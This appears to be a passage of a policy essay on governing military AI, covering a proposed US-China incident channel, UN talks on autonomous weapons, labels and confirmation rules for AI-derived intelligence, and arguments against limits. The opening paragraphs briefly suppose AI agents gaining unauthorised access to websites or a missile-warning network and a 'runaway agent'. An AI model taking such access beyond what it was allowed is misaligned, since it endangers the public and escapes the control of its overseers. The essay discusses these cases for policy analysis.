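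Somebody also has to decide which incidents warrant a call. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests including any case where an AI agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that accidentally shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold could produce so many alerts that officials start ignoring them. A focus on serious harm could miss an agent that enters a missile-warning network without damaging anything, which might be more dangerous than the hospital shutdown.

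Triolo also points out that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. If a company took three days to tell Washington about a runaway agent, Beijing would hear about it at least three days late, even with a fast line between the two governments.

Progress since September has been slow. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent saying in November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Taiwan's United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next round. Public accounts do not make clear whether the meeting took place or produced anything.

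### Rules on autonomous weapons

The main UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. At a meeting in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026, its members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the UN secretary-general had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026.

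A majority of the countries in Geneva favoured binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" instead. The convention works by consensus, which lets a few states delay the rest. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) blames this rule for years of stalemate.

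Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere. In October, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for an instrument, far more states than a treaty needs to get started. Campaigners took this route with anti-personnel mines in 1997, and most countries joined the resulting treaty, but China, Russia and the United States did not. A treaty on autonomous weapons without those three would leave out the rivals whose systems are most likely to face each other in a major war.

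The convention's ban on blinding lasers is the more encouraging precedent. States adopted it in 1995, before any army had widely deployed the weapons, and have largely kept to it. But blinding lasers offered only a modest military advantage, whereas the Pentagon and the Chinese military both expect a great deal from automation.

Even a binding agreement might do little to prevent escalation, because the talks are mainly about protecting civilians and deciding who is responsible for unlawful killings. A ban on weapons that target people would not stop two fleets of drones from shooting at each other. Limits on how long a weapon can operate, how far it can go and how many attacks it can make would be more useful, because they would automatically interrupt an exchange of attacks.

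These talks do not cover nuclear command, because the convention applies only to conventional weapons. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, and several nuclear-armed states voted against it. Nuclear powers' promises about human control therefore remain political commitments without inspections or penalties.

### Checks within one state

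A government can improve its own procedures without waiting for a rival. The chatbot's mistake about the Chinese ship got as far as it did partly because readers could not tell that AI had identified the cargo. A label on the report would have given them a reason to ask for the original manifest.

A label on an intelligence report has to say what the AI did. Suppose AI contributed to 900 of 1,000 reports, usually by tidying up the prose, but a chatbot was the only source of an important claim in 10 of them. If all 900 carried the same label, only about 1 per cent of the labelled reports would have relied on a chatbot in this way, and readers would soon learn to ignore the label. A separate label for those 10 would be worth reading, and it would have to stay attached when somebody copied the claim into another document.

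Independent confirmation goes further by requiring evidence from another source before anyone uses force. Counting sources is not enough. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the UN that several people had described mobile biological-weapons factories in Iraq. Most of the detail came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. A good rule would therefore require people to trace each piece of evidence to its original source, and to count a chatbot's summary of a report as the same source as the report.

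The rule also has to apply while there is still time to wait for confirmation. In the case of the Chinese ship, commanders could have waited before sending aircraft, but a crew under missile attack cannot wait. Commanders who find checking inconvenient could abuse any exception for such emergencies.

Testing automated weapons one at a time can miss dangers that arise when they interact, as in the example of the border drones. A state cannot obtain its rival's software, but it can test its own against many simulated opponents, including some much more aggressive than it expects the rival to be.

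In the simplest case, a state can also calculate how strongly a rival can react before a build-up grows. Suppose the state launches 8 extra drones for every 10 extra that its rival flies, a reaction strength of 0.8. The build-up grows only if the rival's reaction strength is above 1/0.8, or 1.25. If the state reduces its own strength to 0.5, the build-up dies away as long as the rival's strength is below 2. The state gets this protection without having to know or influence the rival's rule. The drawback is a smaller force at the border if the rival really is preparing to attack. Real software would behave less regularly, so a state would still have to run the simulations.

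### The case against limits

Many officials think such restraint would lose them an advantage. BOL News reports American concern that broad limits could strengthen China, while Beijing sees some American restrictions on technology as attempts to stay dominant. Bessent sees no conflict between racing to build better AI and keeping people involved in major operations, but he insists that the United States must stay ahead. On 30 September, the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

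The drawbacks of requiring human approval depend on the weapon. Approval barely slows a strike by intercontinental missiles, so a state whose forces can survive an attack gives up little by requiring it. When a drone is under attack at close range, there is no time to wait for approval, and its radio may not be working. The case against requiring human approval is therefore much stronger for close defence than for nuclear strikes or attacks deep inside another country.

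Other critics doubt that anyone could enforce the limits. A state could keep a person in the process during peacetime, then remove that person with a software update on the first day of a war. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the November agreement. This objection is hard to answer for promises about software, but weaker for rules about visible conduct, like those at sea. It does not apply to labels, locks and tests that a state adopts for its own protection.

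Some strategists worry that safety measures would encourage aggression. An aggressor may be more willing to start a border clash if it knows that the clash will lead to a pause and a telephone call. This follows from Schelling's argument that fear of losing control makes states more careful, and it resembles Pottinger and Turpin's complaint that fear of accidents weakens deterrence. A government can reduce the problem by promising a delayed response. But this promise deters only if the aggressor believes that the response will come and that the forces needed for it will survive until then.

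Rivalry may also leave little room for agreement. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that relations with China allow. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, expects deadly AI mistakes to recur until a catastrophic one forces governments to reconsider. He told VOA that limits are difficult to set because concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war are still lacking.
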